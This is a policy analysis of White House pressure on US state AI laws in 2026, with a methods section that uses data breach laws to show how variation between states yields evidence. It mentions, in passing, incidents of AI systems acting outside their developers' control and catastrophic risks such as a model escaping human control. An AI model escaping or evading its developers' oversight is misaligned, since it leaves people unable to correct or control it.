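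The states that passed AI laws did not look very different from the others. By July, 61 percent of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had passed one, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. States with new AI laws averaged $742 million in federal broadband grants, compared with $921 million for states without them. This gap is weak evidence on whether the states with the most to lose held back, because Brennen calculated that it would reverse once California passed a law, which California did in September. The comparison also uses each state's total grant, while Trump's order threatens only the leftover part.

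Counts of laws can also hide dilution, because trackers count a law creating a study committee the same as SB 53. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorted 144 of the laws from 2025 by what they required. Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 covered only government use of AI, and 27 contained no mandates. Colorado's replacement for its AI Act counts as a law enacted in 2026, though it removed most of what the old act required.

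The subjects of the new laws did change. In 2025 only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to form an emotional relationship with the user. By July 2026 another 14 states had done so, eight of them under full Republican control. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. By July only Illinois was about to add a law on frontier models.

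Trump's order may have encouraged this shift, since it exempts child safety and data centers from the national law he wants Congress to pass. Some legislators probably read the exemption as a promise that he would leave such state laws alone. But MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) attributes much of legislators' interest in chatbots to reports linking companion chatbots to suicides, and the two laws from 2025 gave other states a text to copy.

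### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), closely resembled California's SB 53. The bill, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It also protected employees who reported safety concerns. According to The Next Web (2026), it applied only to companies that used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it capped penalties at $1 million. A Utah House committee backed it on January 27 with no votes against (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

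On February 12, the White House office that deals with state governments sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." Officials gave no legal argument and did not threaten a lawsuit or a loss of grants. According to Axios' *Scoop*, White House staff had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks without proposing changes that would make the bill acceptable.

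The bill never got a final vote. The House "circled" it, setting it aside on the calendar, on February 5, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). That was a week before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused that step. The phone calls might have, since they began at about the same time. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* instead dates the memo to a few days before the House majority leader moved to circle the bill.

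The circled bill could still have returned to the floor in the month it had left, but the memo probably hurt its chances during that time. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that favored the bill, said the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it," according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. House Speaker Mike Schultz, a Republican, said legislators would keep studying the proposal and that he understood the administration's concerns. The House filed the bill among its unpassed bills on March 6, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

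Another bill from the same session supports McKay's account. The governor signed HB 276, which covers fake intimate images and labels that show where digital content came from, on March 24, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) overlooks this bill when it reports that Utah passed none of its AI bills. Utah legislators were still willing to regulate AI, but they dropped HB 286, the bill the White House had attacked. Lobbying by developers could have produced the same pattern, because HB 286 was also the bill that would have bound them.

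A week after the memo, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the administration's interference and said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The bill still died before it reached him.

Fifty-one Republican state legislators wrote to Trump on March 3, asking him to stop trying to block state AI laws. They praised his wider AI policy but complained of officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states" and called states "laboratories of democracy." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI* (2026) reproduces the letter and its signers' names. The signers came from 22 states, but 13 were from Ohio. Only two were from Utah and two from Tennessee, and none came from Florida, Missouri, Nebraska or Louisiana, where the White House also lobbied. Most signers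 were therefore protesting pressure on colleagues in other states, which carried less risk than resisting pressure over their own bills.

### Nebraska and Tennessee

Tennessee's SB 2171, sponsored by Republican senator Ken Yager, originally set safety and transparency duties for frontier developers and chatbot companies. Yager praised the bill before a Senate committee on March 24, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On April 7, he asked another committee to remove the frontier duties, saying that the White House had phoned that morning and that the amendment came "at the suggestion of the White House." He said the bill now covered "only chatbots," as Axios' *Scoop* on the two states reported.

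This meets most of the tests for a chilling effect. The bill was advancing, the call came on the day of the change, and the amendment removed exactly what federal officials disliked. Yager had an incentive to mention the White House, because its approval would reassure Republicans on the committee. He may also have been trying to please the president, not acting out of fear. But he had defended the frontier rules two weeks earlier, so he probably did not decide on his own that they were a mistake.

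Nebraska's LB 1083 followed the same course. Republican senator Tanya Storer modeled it on the transparency laws of California and New York. After White House officials spoke to legislators about it, an amendment limited it to chatbots. Storer has not explained the change publicly, so the evidence of White House influence is weaker than in Tennessee. In April, Nebraska became the fourth state to pass a chatbot law that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

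Both amendments clearly diluted the bills, but they did not necessarily make the states easier on AI companies. Tennessee also passed SB 1493, which makes it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. People can sue for $150,000 in damages, and courts can order a company to shut down or retrain a model. Engine calls this the most aggressive line drawn by any legislature. A small start-up could break that law, whereas the frontier rules that Yager removed would have covered only a few very large developers. The White House's choice of which bill to weaken therefore fits better with a wish to stop California's safety rules from spreading before Congress could write a national standard than with a wish mainly to protect small companies from heavy regulation.

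### Broadband money in Missouri and Virginia

Missouri state senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, proposed a bill to make the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for the harm the systems cause, ban harmful deepfakes and deny AI legal personhood. During the floor debate, two fellow Republicans cited Trump's order against the bill and said the state might lose broadband money that their rural constituents needed, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal.

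Accounts of the amount differ, with Mitchell giving almost $90 million and MultiState $900 million. Legislators also had trouble judging the risk, because the Commerce Department had published neither its list of offending laws nor the funding condition. Nicola replied that Texas had passed an AI law without losing any money, but the bill still stalled.

Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to defend the bill. Meyer told him it was too broad and that some penalties were "a bit steep." By April 10 Nicola was working on an eleventh version, which would go easier on developers but keep the liability for deepfakes. He also said that threats to withhold federal money made him want to "push back even harder." The threat affected the bill through his colleagues, who could delay it regardless of his views.

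Missouri's bill might have failed even without White House pressure. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed one by mid-year. Companies resist liability rules more than any other kind, whether or not the White House is involved.

Virginia is a more surprising case because Democrats had just taken control of its government. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says the threat to broadband funding helped persuade legislators there to hold back. They ended their session in March without passing any of the 14 AI bills that LexBlog was tracking. The session ended within days of the Commerce Department's March 11 deadline, so legislators made most of their decisions before anyone knew that the department would miss it. They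 did pass HB 797, which orders a study of independent organizations that could check AI systems against safety standards. Ordering the study posed very little risk to the state because it costs companies nothing.

If Virginia's legislators held back over money, that would support the decision model's prediction that a large financial threat can deter even the president's opponents. But no legislator is on record giving that reason, and there are other possible explanations. Virginia's previous governor, a Republican, vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025, and a new governor's first session is often crowded with other business.

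### The Florida House

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that included protections for minors. In February, the White House contacted the speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, a fellow Republican, to oppose it. The state Senate passed the bill in early March, but Perez refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view. The Senate passed a bill again in a special session that spring, but it died immediately in the House, LexBlog reports.

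Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that officials who hold "a choke point in politics" get intimidated. This describes the White House's method in Florida well, since it needed to persuade only the House speaker, Perez, and not a majority of members. It is less certain that Perez was intimidated, because he said he agreed with the administration and had clashed with DeSantis over other issues before. Florida therefore resembles the Texas tuition case, in which federal action helped officials get a result they already wanted. The White House's opposition may still have made it easier for Perez to hold out against a governor of his own party.

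The order's exemption for child safety did not protect every bill about children, including Utah's HB 286, which required child protection plans. Florida's protections for minors also prompted a call.

Louisiana legislators shelved several AI bills in the spring at about the time the White House contacted them, according to Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations*. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists Louisiana among at least six Republican-controlled states where the White House lobbied against AI bills. The timing suggests a connection, but without a statement from a sponsor or a record of what the White House asked for, it is unclear whether legislators shelved the bills because of the contact or for ordinary reasons.

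### How Colorado came to repeal its AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, the 2024 AI Act, was the first broad state law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Senate Bill 26-189 replaced it before it took effect.

| Subject | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | "Reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination | None |
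| Risk management program | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation for customers | Required | Required, with lighter duties |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required, with more information after an unfavorable decision |
| Human review of a decision | Right to appeal | Right to "meaningful" review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
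| Start date | February 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The act had required companies to look for and prevent discrimination. Under the replacement, a company must tell people that it uses an automated system, explain unfavorable decisions and offer human review of them. An applicant can still contest a rejection, but no one has to check whether the system rejects one group more often than another, and a single applicant usually cannot see that pattern.

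The order of events suggests that federal action caused little of this. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act when he signed it in May 2024. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed its start date that August. Polis organized a working group to rewrite the act in October 2025, and Trump signed his order, which names Colorado, that December. The working group published its proposed replacement in mid-March 2026. The first-quarter report from CAID (2026), which tracks Colorado's AI bills, already described the governor's proposal as a plan to repeal and replace the act.

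xAI sued on April 9, more than three weeks after the working group published its plan, so the lawsuit cannot have produced the plan. The Justice Department intervened on April 24, and a court paused enforcement. The state Senate passed SB 189 by 34 votes to 1 in early May, and Polis signed it on May 14. Trump's order might have influenced the plan, because the group was still working when he signed the order. But industry groups had been attacking the same duties since 2024, and Polis, who chose the group, shared many of their objections.

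The lawsuits may have helped the bill pass. They gave supporters of the 2024 act a reason to accept a weaker law, because a court might have left them with no law at all. When the working group published its draft, MultiState thought it was unclear whether legislators would accept it, since they had failed to agree for two years. Seven weeks later, almost every senator voted for the replacement bill.

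Timing was another reason to replace the old act. The legislature had to adjourn by May 13, and the act was due to take effect on June 30. The court's pause made that deadline less urgent, so a determined majority could have kept the act and let the judge decide, but hardly any senators wanted to. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored the new bill.

Developments in other states also suggest that the broad approach was failing for reasons internal to the states. By July 2025, five months before Trump's order, every other comprehensive state AI bill had stalled, been vetoed or lost most of its content, according to Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What’s Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025). In Connecticut, where two broad bills had failed in earlier sessions, Senator James Maroney had scaled back his third attempt by March 2026 to try to win over a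 skeptical Democratic governor.

Moehlecke's test here is whether bills like Colorado's slowed after the Justice Department joined the suit. There is little evidence, because few such bills were left and many legislatures had finished or nearly finished their sessions by April 24. But what happened in Colorado did not deter New York's Senate, which passed the New York AI Act, a Colorado-style bill with independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June.

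Colorado continued to regulate other uses of AI in the same session. It restricted AI in mental health therapy, barred health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated group data, and passed a chatbot safety law. In August, the attorney general published draft rules for SB 189 and the chatbot law, while the FTC still cited SB 189 as an example in its proposed policy statement.

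Colorado's repeal is therefore a weak example of a chilling effect. The federal intervention probably made a replacement more certain and may have sped it up, but the state would most likely have dropped the main duties anyway, because Polis and the industry had been working toward repeal for two years.

### The late changes to New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended law drops that ban, cuts the maximum fine to $1 million and copies much of its structure from SB 53. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026),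 it also limits the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The changes seriously weakened the bill, but their direction is evidence against federal pressure as the cause. Hochul moved the law closer to California's, which the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had criticized as part of a patchwork of state rules. A governor who mainly feared a federal lawsuit would be unlikely to choose that model. New York also kept a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's usual deadline of 15 days. The timing does make federal influence plausible, because a draft of Trump's order leaked in November, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill.

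Industry opposition explains the changes better. Developers already had to comply with SB 53, so a matching law in New York added little to their obligations. Matching California may also have addressed the federal argument that developers cannot cope with many different rules, but companies had made that argument long before Trump adopted it.

Events after the signing are better evidence of the federal threat's effect. By March 2026 the Justice Department's task force had been in place for two months, and the Commerce Department's list was overdue. Worried legislators could have used the amendments to weaken the law again. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) found that legislators instead enacted what the governor's office had asked for in December.

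### Illinois and California go further

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in late May 2026, a month after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case. The bill combines the main duties of the California and New York laws and adds a requirement that, from 2028, large frontier developers hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The vote was nearly unanimous, with most Republican legislators in favor. The sponsor, Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent." By October Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

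The states that considered frontier rules in 2026 make a useful comparison because their bills started from similar texts.

| State | Party in control | Reported White House contact | What happened to the frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Republican | Calls and a memo | Died without a final vote |
| Nebraska | Republican | Talks with legislators | Removed |
| Tennessee | Republican | Phone call | Removed |
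| Connecticut | Democratic | None | Only protection for whistleblowers passed |
| New York | Democratic | None | 2025 law amended as agreed |
| Illinois | Democratic | None | Passed, with audits added |

The pattern fits the prediction that threats deter the president's allies more than his opponents. Connecticut fits less well, because legislators there also left out the rules on risk assessments and incident reports, although nobody reported a call from Washington. Companies' positions also differed between states. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills before, endorsed the one in Illinois as "reverse federalism," meaning that a few large states would set a standard for the whole country. Six states are too few to determine how much of the difference came from party loyalty, federal calls or the companies' positions. Tennessee is the most convincing case because the bill's sponsor there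 named the cause.

California offers evidence against a chilling effect. In 2025, before Trump's order, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act," a bill to limit employers' use of AI in decisions about workers. In September 2026 he signed a bill of the same name that requires a person to review a dismissal before an employer relies on AI to carry it out. He also signed laws on AI in health care and legal work. Legislators passed fewer than half of the 96 AI bills they considered that year, but California often drops many bills.

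California also went beyond SB 53 by passing two bills to create independent organizations that verify frontier models and to register their auditors by 2029. Newsom ordered officials to finish the framework for those organizations by May 2027. MultiState links the rush to legislate in California, New York and Illinois to the resignation of an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, and to incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control. Public alarm makes legislators value a safety law more, so the same federal threat is less likely to stop it.

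PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that technology lobbyists are moving from blocking state rules to making them consistent. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wants a single national approach. Writing for the association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) said that nearly every state with a 2026 legislative session had introduced AI legislation, and that the association expects more in 2027.

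In September MultiState judged that federal threats had "proved ineffective," citing the Commerce Department's missed deadlines and the lack of federal lawsuits. It also said that federal pressure and industry opposition had stalled state regulation early in the year. These statements can both be true if the threats worked mainly before legislators knew how little would follow. Most Republican-run legislatures met in those early months, and a bill that died in March 2026 generally had to wait for the next session.

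The 2027 sessions will show whether those bills were only delayed. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expects the debate to return in Utah, perhaps with a stronger bill. In Texas, legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by November 20, including proposals on safety oversight and on reporting incidents in which AI systems go rogue. But Democrats won the Texas governorship and House that month, so a safety law there would be weak evidence that Republicans had stopped worrying about the White House. Utah is a better test because Republicans will again control the legislature and the bill's sponsor already knows that the administration objects.

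## How state policy differences produce evidence

When Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee dropped their rules for frontier developers in 2026, researchers lost three places where they could have studied the effects of such rules. People who defend state experiments usually describe this opportunity to learn in words from New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann, a 1932 Supreme Court case.

Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and a state commission could refuse one if a town already had enough suppliers. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued to stop Liebmann from opening a plant without one. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The majority said that a state may experiment, but that calling an arbitrary restriction an experiment does not make it constitutional. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He conceded that nobody knew whether limiting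 competition would ease the Depression, but thought the courts should let states find out. He wrote that a "courageous State" could choose to "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Supporters of state power have since used the idea at the Court in cases on medical marijuana, physician-assisted suicide and jury procedure, according to *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007).

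If Oklahoma had been allowed to license ice makers, finding out whether licensing worked would still have required other states without the rule, ice price records kept the same way in each state, and a way to separate the effect of the license from the effect of a cool summer. Legislators elsewhere would then have had to act on the findings. State data breach laws came unusually close to meeting these conditions, and researchers still disagree about whether the laws work.

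### Comparing changes instead of levels

Breach notification laws require companies that lose personal data to tell the people affected. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Legislators expected the laws to reduce identity theft because people who were notified could freeze their credit or warn their bank, and companies would guard data better to avoid having to notify anyone.

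*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was an early attempt to measure the effect of these laws. Comparing one state before and after its law would have been misleading because reports of identity theft were rising nationally, from 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 84 in 2005, according to a draft by Romanosky and colleagues. Comparing states with and without a law would have made the laws look harmful, because the five states that still had no law at the end of 2009 had the lowest average rates.

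Difference-in-differences avoids both problems by comparing changes. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates the method by comparing Colorado, which had adopted a law, with New Mexico, which had not. The figures are identity theft reports per 100,000 people.

| State | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
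| Colorado's change minus New Mexico's | | | −8 |

Subtracting each state's 2006 figure from its 2007 figure removes constant differences between the states, such as New Mexico's lower usual rate. Subtracting New Mexico's change from Colorado's then removes changes common to both states that year. By this estimate, the law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people.

The estimate is right only if Colorado's reports would have risen by 4.5 without the law, as New Mexico's did. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't observe Colorado without its law, so they check whether reports changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. Even if they did, anything else that affected reports only in Colorado in 2007 would look like an effect of the law. A two-state comparison can therefore illustrate the method, but it is not enough to measure a law's effect.

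### The estimate for breach notification laws

Romanosky and colleagues tested whether identity theft reports in a state fell, compared with the state's own past and the national trend, once its law took effect. They used monthly data on reports that consumers in all 50 states sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped into half-years for a total of 800 observations. Their statistical model gave each state its own baseline and each half-year its own national level. It also controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws on credit freezes and free credit reports.

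States adopted the laws at different times, so late adopters could serve as comparisons for early ones. Eight states followed California in 2005, 19 in 2006, eight in 2007, six in 2008 and three in 2009. Timing within a year also matters. Colorado's law took effect in 2006, so Kesari's "before" figure for that state already includes some months under the law.

The method would have failed if rising identity theft had led states to pass the laws. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign of this. States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, and the time from filing a bill to signing it ranged from less than a month to almost two years. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error, an afterthought and a news story on page three. Such accidents are useful to researchers because they are unrelated to the amount of identity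 theft in a state.

The published estimate is that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent. The draft gives 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. There are several reasons for caution:

- **The size of the effect.** The data cover identity theft from every cause, and company breaches account for at most about 35 percent of the cases whose cause is known. If the laws prevented only thefts that began with a breach, they would have had to prevent about one in six of them. That is a lot for a letter that many people ignore.
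- **The choice of model.** When the draft measured reports per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4 percent and only marginally significant.
- **Later work on the method.** Kesari notes that models of this kind can give biased results when states adopt a law at different times.

An earlier version of the same study, which Romanosky and colleagues presented at a conference in 2008, used data up to 2007 and reached a different conclusion. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that the reduction in identity theft was only 2 percent. This was not statistically significant, and a trade publication announced that the laws did not reduce identity theft. The security expert Adam Shostack objected that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," and that the data might not be good enough. The later estimate, with two more years of data, suggests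 that he had a point.

### What the differences between the laws add

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used the same spread of laws and found no fall in the number or size of breaches, nor any longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. They consider these results precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect. Breaches are difficult to count, however, because the laws make companies disclose breaches they would once have hidden. A law could reduce breaches but leave the count unchanged because a larger share becomes public.

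Kesari used a method called synthetic control to test which parts of the laws worked. For each type of provision, he compared each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates had closely matched its own.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people whose data was lost | −5.6% |
| Notify the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.6% |
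| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Notify if a thief takes encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| Notify even if the company thinks the risk of harm is low | +4.9% |

These estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff also found that notifying regulators helped, but it found opposite effects for encryption rules, deadlines and low-risk breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled." But Kesari could not have studied the question if every state had passed the same text. The laws shared a basic duty and differed in their details, much as they would in a designed experiment.

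The disagreement affects the argument over preemption. Greenwood and Vaaler conclude that a single federal law might succeed where the state laws failed. Kesari wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, because a uniform rule could block provisions that work better than the basic duty.

Most states copied California's law before there was published evidence on whether it worked. By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed a law, and the first published estimate of the laws' effects appeared in 2011. Legislators in those states could use the results only to amend their laws, as many states have done, or to decide whether to keep them.

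### When a law affects other states

Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country" holds only if an experiment stays inside one state. Breach laws reach further because they protect a state's residents wherever the company is. A retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' data must notify them under California's law. Vaaler (2023) points out in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* that large firms have customers in almost every state. California's law therefore reached them at once, and a firm that responded by improving its security would have protected its customers in New Mexico too.

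When a state's law also benefits other states, comparing those states usually makes a good law look weaker than it is. If New Mexico gets half as much benefit from Colorado's law as Colorado does, a comparison of the two will show only half of the law's effect in Colorado. Romanosky and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover nationally by checking whether a new law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant sign of it. Kesari suspects that late adopters gained less because national companies had already adjusted to the early laws.

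Political scientists and lawyers have mixed views on spillovers, the effects of one state's law in other states. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* calls them an essential part of democracy and cites Vermont's rule on labeling genetically modified food, which also bound producers with no facilities there. But spillovers make research harder, because a rule that changes an industry nationwide leaves no unaffected state for comparison.

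### How many states a study needs

Even without spillovers, a small number of adopting states limits what anyone can learn. Suppose researchers compare the average change in an outcome in *T* states that adopt a law with the average change in *C* states that do not. If these changes vary from state to state with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is about

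2.8 × 10 × √(1/*T* + 1/*C*) percent.

The square root reflects how much two averages can differ by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to one in twenty, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| States with the law | States without it | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 20% |
| 4 | 46 | 15% |
| 10 | 40 | 10% |
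| 25 | 25 | 8% |
| 49 | 1 | 28% |

If only two states adopted a law that cut an injury or a crime by 15 percent, the effect would probably go unnoticed. Adding comparison states hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would lower the detection threshold only from 20.2 to 19.8 percent. The balance between adopting and comparison states also matters, which is why the last row is the worst.

None of these comparisons could reliably detect a 6 percent effect. Romanosky and colleagues did better because they had many half-years of data and could account for some of the variation between states. Their draft reports a standard error of 2 percentage points, so they could reliably detect an effect of about 5.6 percent. They found an effect of almost exactly that size, so they might well have missed it with slightly noisier data.

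The formula gives overly optimistic results when very few states adopt a rule. It assumes that researchers know how much states normally vary and that averages behave predictably, but researchers cannot tell from two states whether the changes there are typical. If hackers broke into one state's tax agency that year, that event alone would shift the two-state average. Neighboring states also tend to experience the same events, so two neighbors provide less information than two unrelated states.

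### Do states behave like laboratories?

Brandeis said that a state could experiment, but he didn't say that it would want to. A state that tries a new policy bears the harm if it fails, while other states can copy a success without taking the same risk. Wiseman and Owen argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that this free-riding and officials' dislike of risk discourage states from experimenting. They also note that experiments differ in rigor, for example in how well they control for other causes. Legislators rarely design laws so that their effects can be measured.

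*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models states with different preferences that choose whether to experiment and which policy to try. The states would learn the most if they tried fairly similar policies, because a result is more useful to a neighbor that might want the same policy. But a state that wants to prevent others from free-riding on its experiment has a reason to choose a policy they will not want to copy. As a result, the states in the model try policies that are too different and learn less from one another than they could.

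The proposed remedy is some federal involvement. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that states would work better as laboratories under a "clumsy central government," one that can nudge them in the same direction but cannot dictate much. A defender of Trump's campaign against state AI rules could cite this, since the administration also complains that state rules differ too much. But the nudge in the model is meant to get more out of state experiments, whereas White House officials told Utah's legislators that their bill was unfixable and offered no version the White House would accept.

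Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that networks of interest groups, activists and funders supply much of the innovation that people credit to state governments. They say courts should set fair rules for competition between these networks instead of trying to protect state autonomy. The spread of Virginia's privacy law, which Amazon reportedly drafted, fits their account well. If they are right, a federal threat may move an experiment instead of ending it, because a network that loses in one state can take its bill to a friendlier one.

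States seem to have learned from one another's results, at least in the late 1990s. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) compared pairs of states to see whether one had copied the other's changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered most when the change lowered costs, and when legislatures rather than agencies made it.

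Since then, party has become more important. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether the earlier adopters were concentrated among the states most like it in location, population and economy, voting, or party control. Until 2000 the best predictor was adoption by nearby states. In the 2010s the coefficient for location was still 0.42, but for states where one party ran the whole government, the coefficient for adoption by states under the same party was 0.64.

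State decisions about Medicaid have become more partisan. When the program began in 1966, how a state voted did not predict how soon it joined. When the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of expanding Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, Republican-voting states held back, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduced in 2000. It spread mainly through the West when they used the 1990s patterns of adoption, but with those of the 2010s it went to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. These patterns are mostly descriptive. States under the same party may copy each other because they trust each other's results, or because they want the same things and would have passed the same laws anyway. But among policies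 that economists had evaluated, party politics came to matter more for the spread of both effective and ineffective ones, which is not what one would expect if legislators mainly followed the evidence.

### How chill reduces the evidence

A threat that deters two states weakens the evidence much more when few states would otherwise have adopted the rule. If four states would have adopted it and two back down, the smallest detectable effect in the example above rises from 15 to 20 percent. If twenty would have adopted it and two back down, the smallest detectable effect stays at about 8 percent. Federal pressure on a new kind of law therefore weakens the evidence most in the first few years, when few states have acted and legislators know the least.

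Researchers need some states without a rule to compare with those that have one. Kesari had to leave the last states to adopt breach laws out of his main estimate because no states without a law remained for comparison. A federal threat that had kept twenty states from acting would have made his work easier. But such a threat helps only when most states would otherwise adopt a rule and the holdouts resemble the adopters. Federal threats deter the president's allies more than his opponents, so the states that still adopt a rule will mostly be run by the opposing party. Those states also tend to change their health, labor and consumer laws at about the same time, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of one change for that of another. The breach laws were informative because states adopted them at haphazard times, and a threat makes the timing depend more on politics.

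A party-line split also makes the results harder to use. If states now mostly follow states governed by the same party, a Republican legislature may learn little from a policy that succeeds in California, even if it would have accepted the same result from Utah.

The threat of litigation also reduces variety among the states that do act. A legislature that fears a lawsuit has a reason to copy whichever text has attracted the least federal attention, or to cut the duties that federal officials have criticized. The laws then become more alike, and researchers cannot compare, for example, a version that requires audits with one that requires only disclosure. Callander and Harstad's warning about too much variety is consistent with this, because it concerns states that pursue policies their neighbors would never want. Researchers could learn from breach laws, by contrast, because those laws had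 the same aim and differed in one provision or another.

A law that a state passes but does not enforce can be worse for research than no law, because researchers still count it as an adoption. Suppose ten states adopt a rule that would cut some harm by 10 percent if enforced, an effect just large enough to detect. If five of them bring no cases and companies there ignore the rule, the average effect across the ten falls to 5 percent. Researchers would probably find nothing significant, and opponents could cite the result as evidence that the rule does not work.

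## What state AI safety rules could teach and what losing them would cost

How much researchers can learn from a state AI rule depends on where companies change their behavior because of it. A frontier developer writes one safety plan for all its customers, so once California makes it publish the plan, a second state with the same rule adds little evidence. When Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee dropped their frontier rules in 2026, researchers lost less evidence than it might seem, because California's rules already covered the same companies. Laws on hiring software, insurance claims and chatbots for minors mainly affect people in the state that passed them, so measuring their effects takes many states. Utah also runs supervised trials, in which companies test products under state oversight in exchange for relief from some rules.

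### Duties on frontier developers

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. A frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks an AI system carries out on its own, or a model that escapes human control. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law sets no standards or methods for the framework but requires the company to follow what it writes. The company must update the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of changing it. The framework must also cover models that only the company's employees use.

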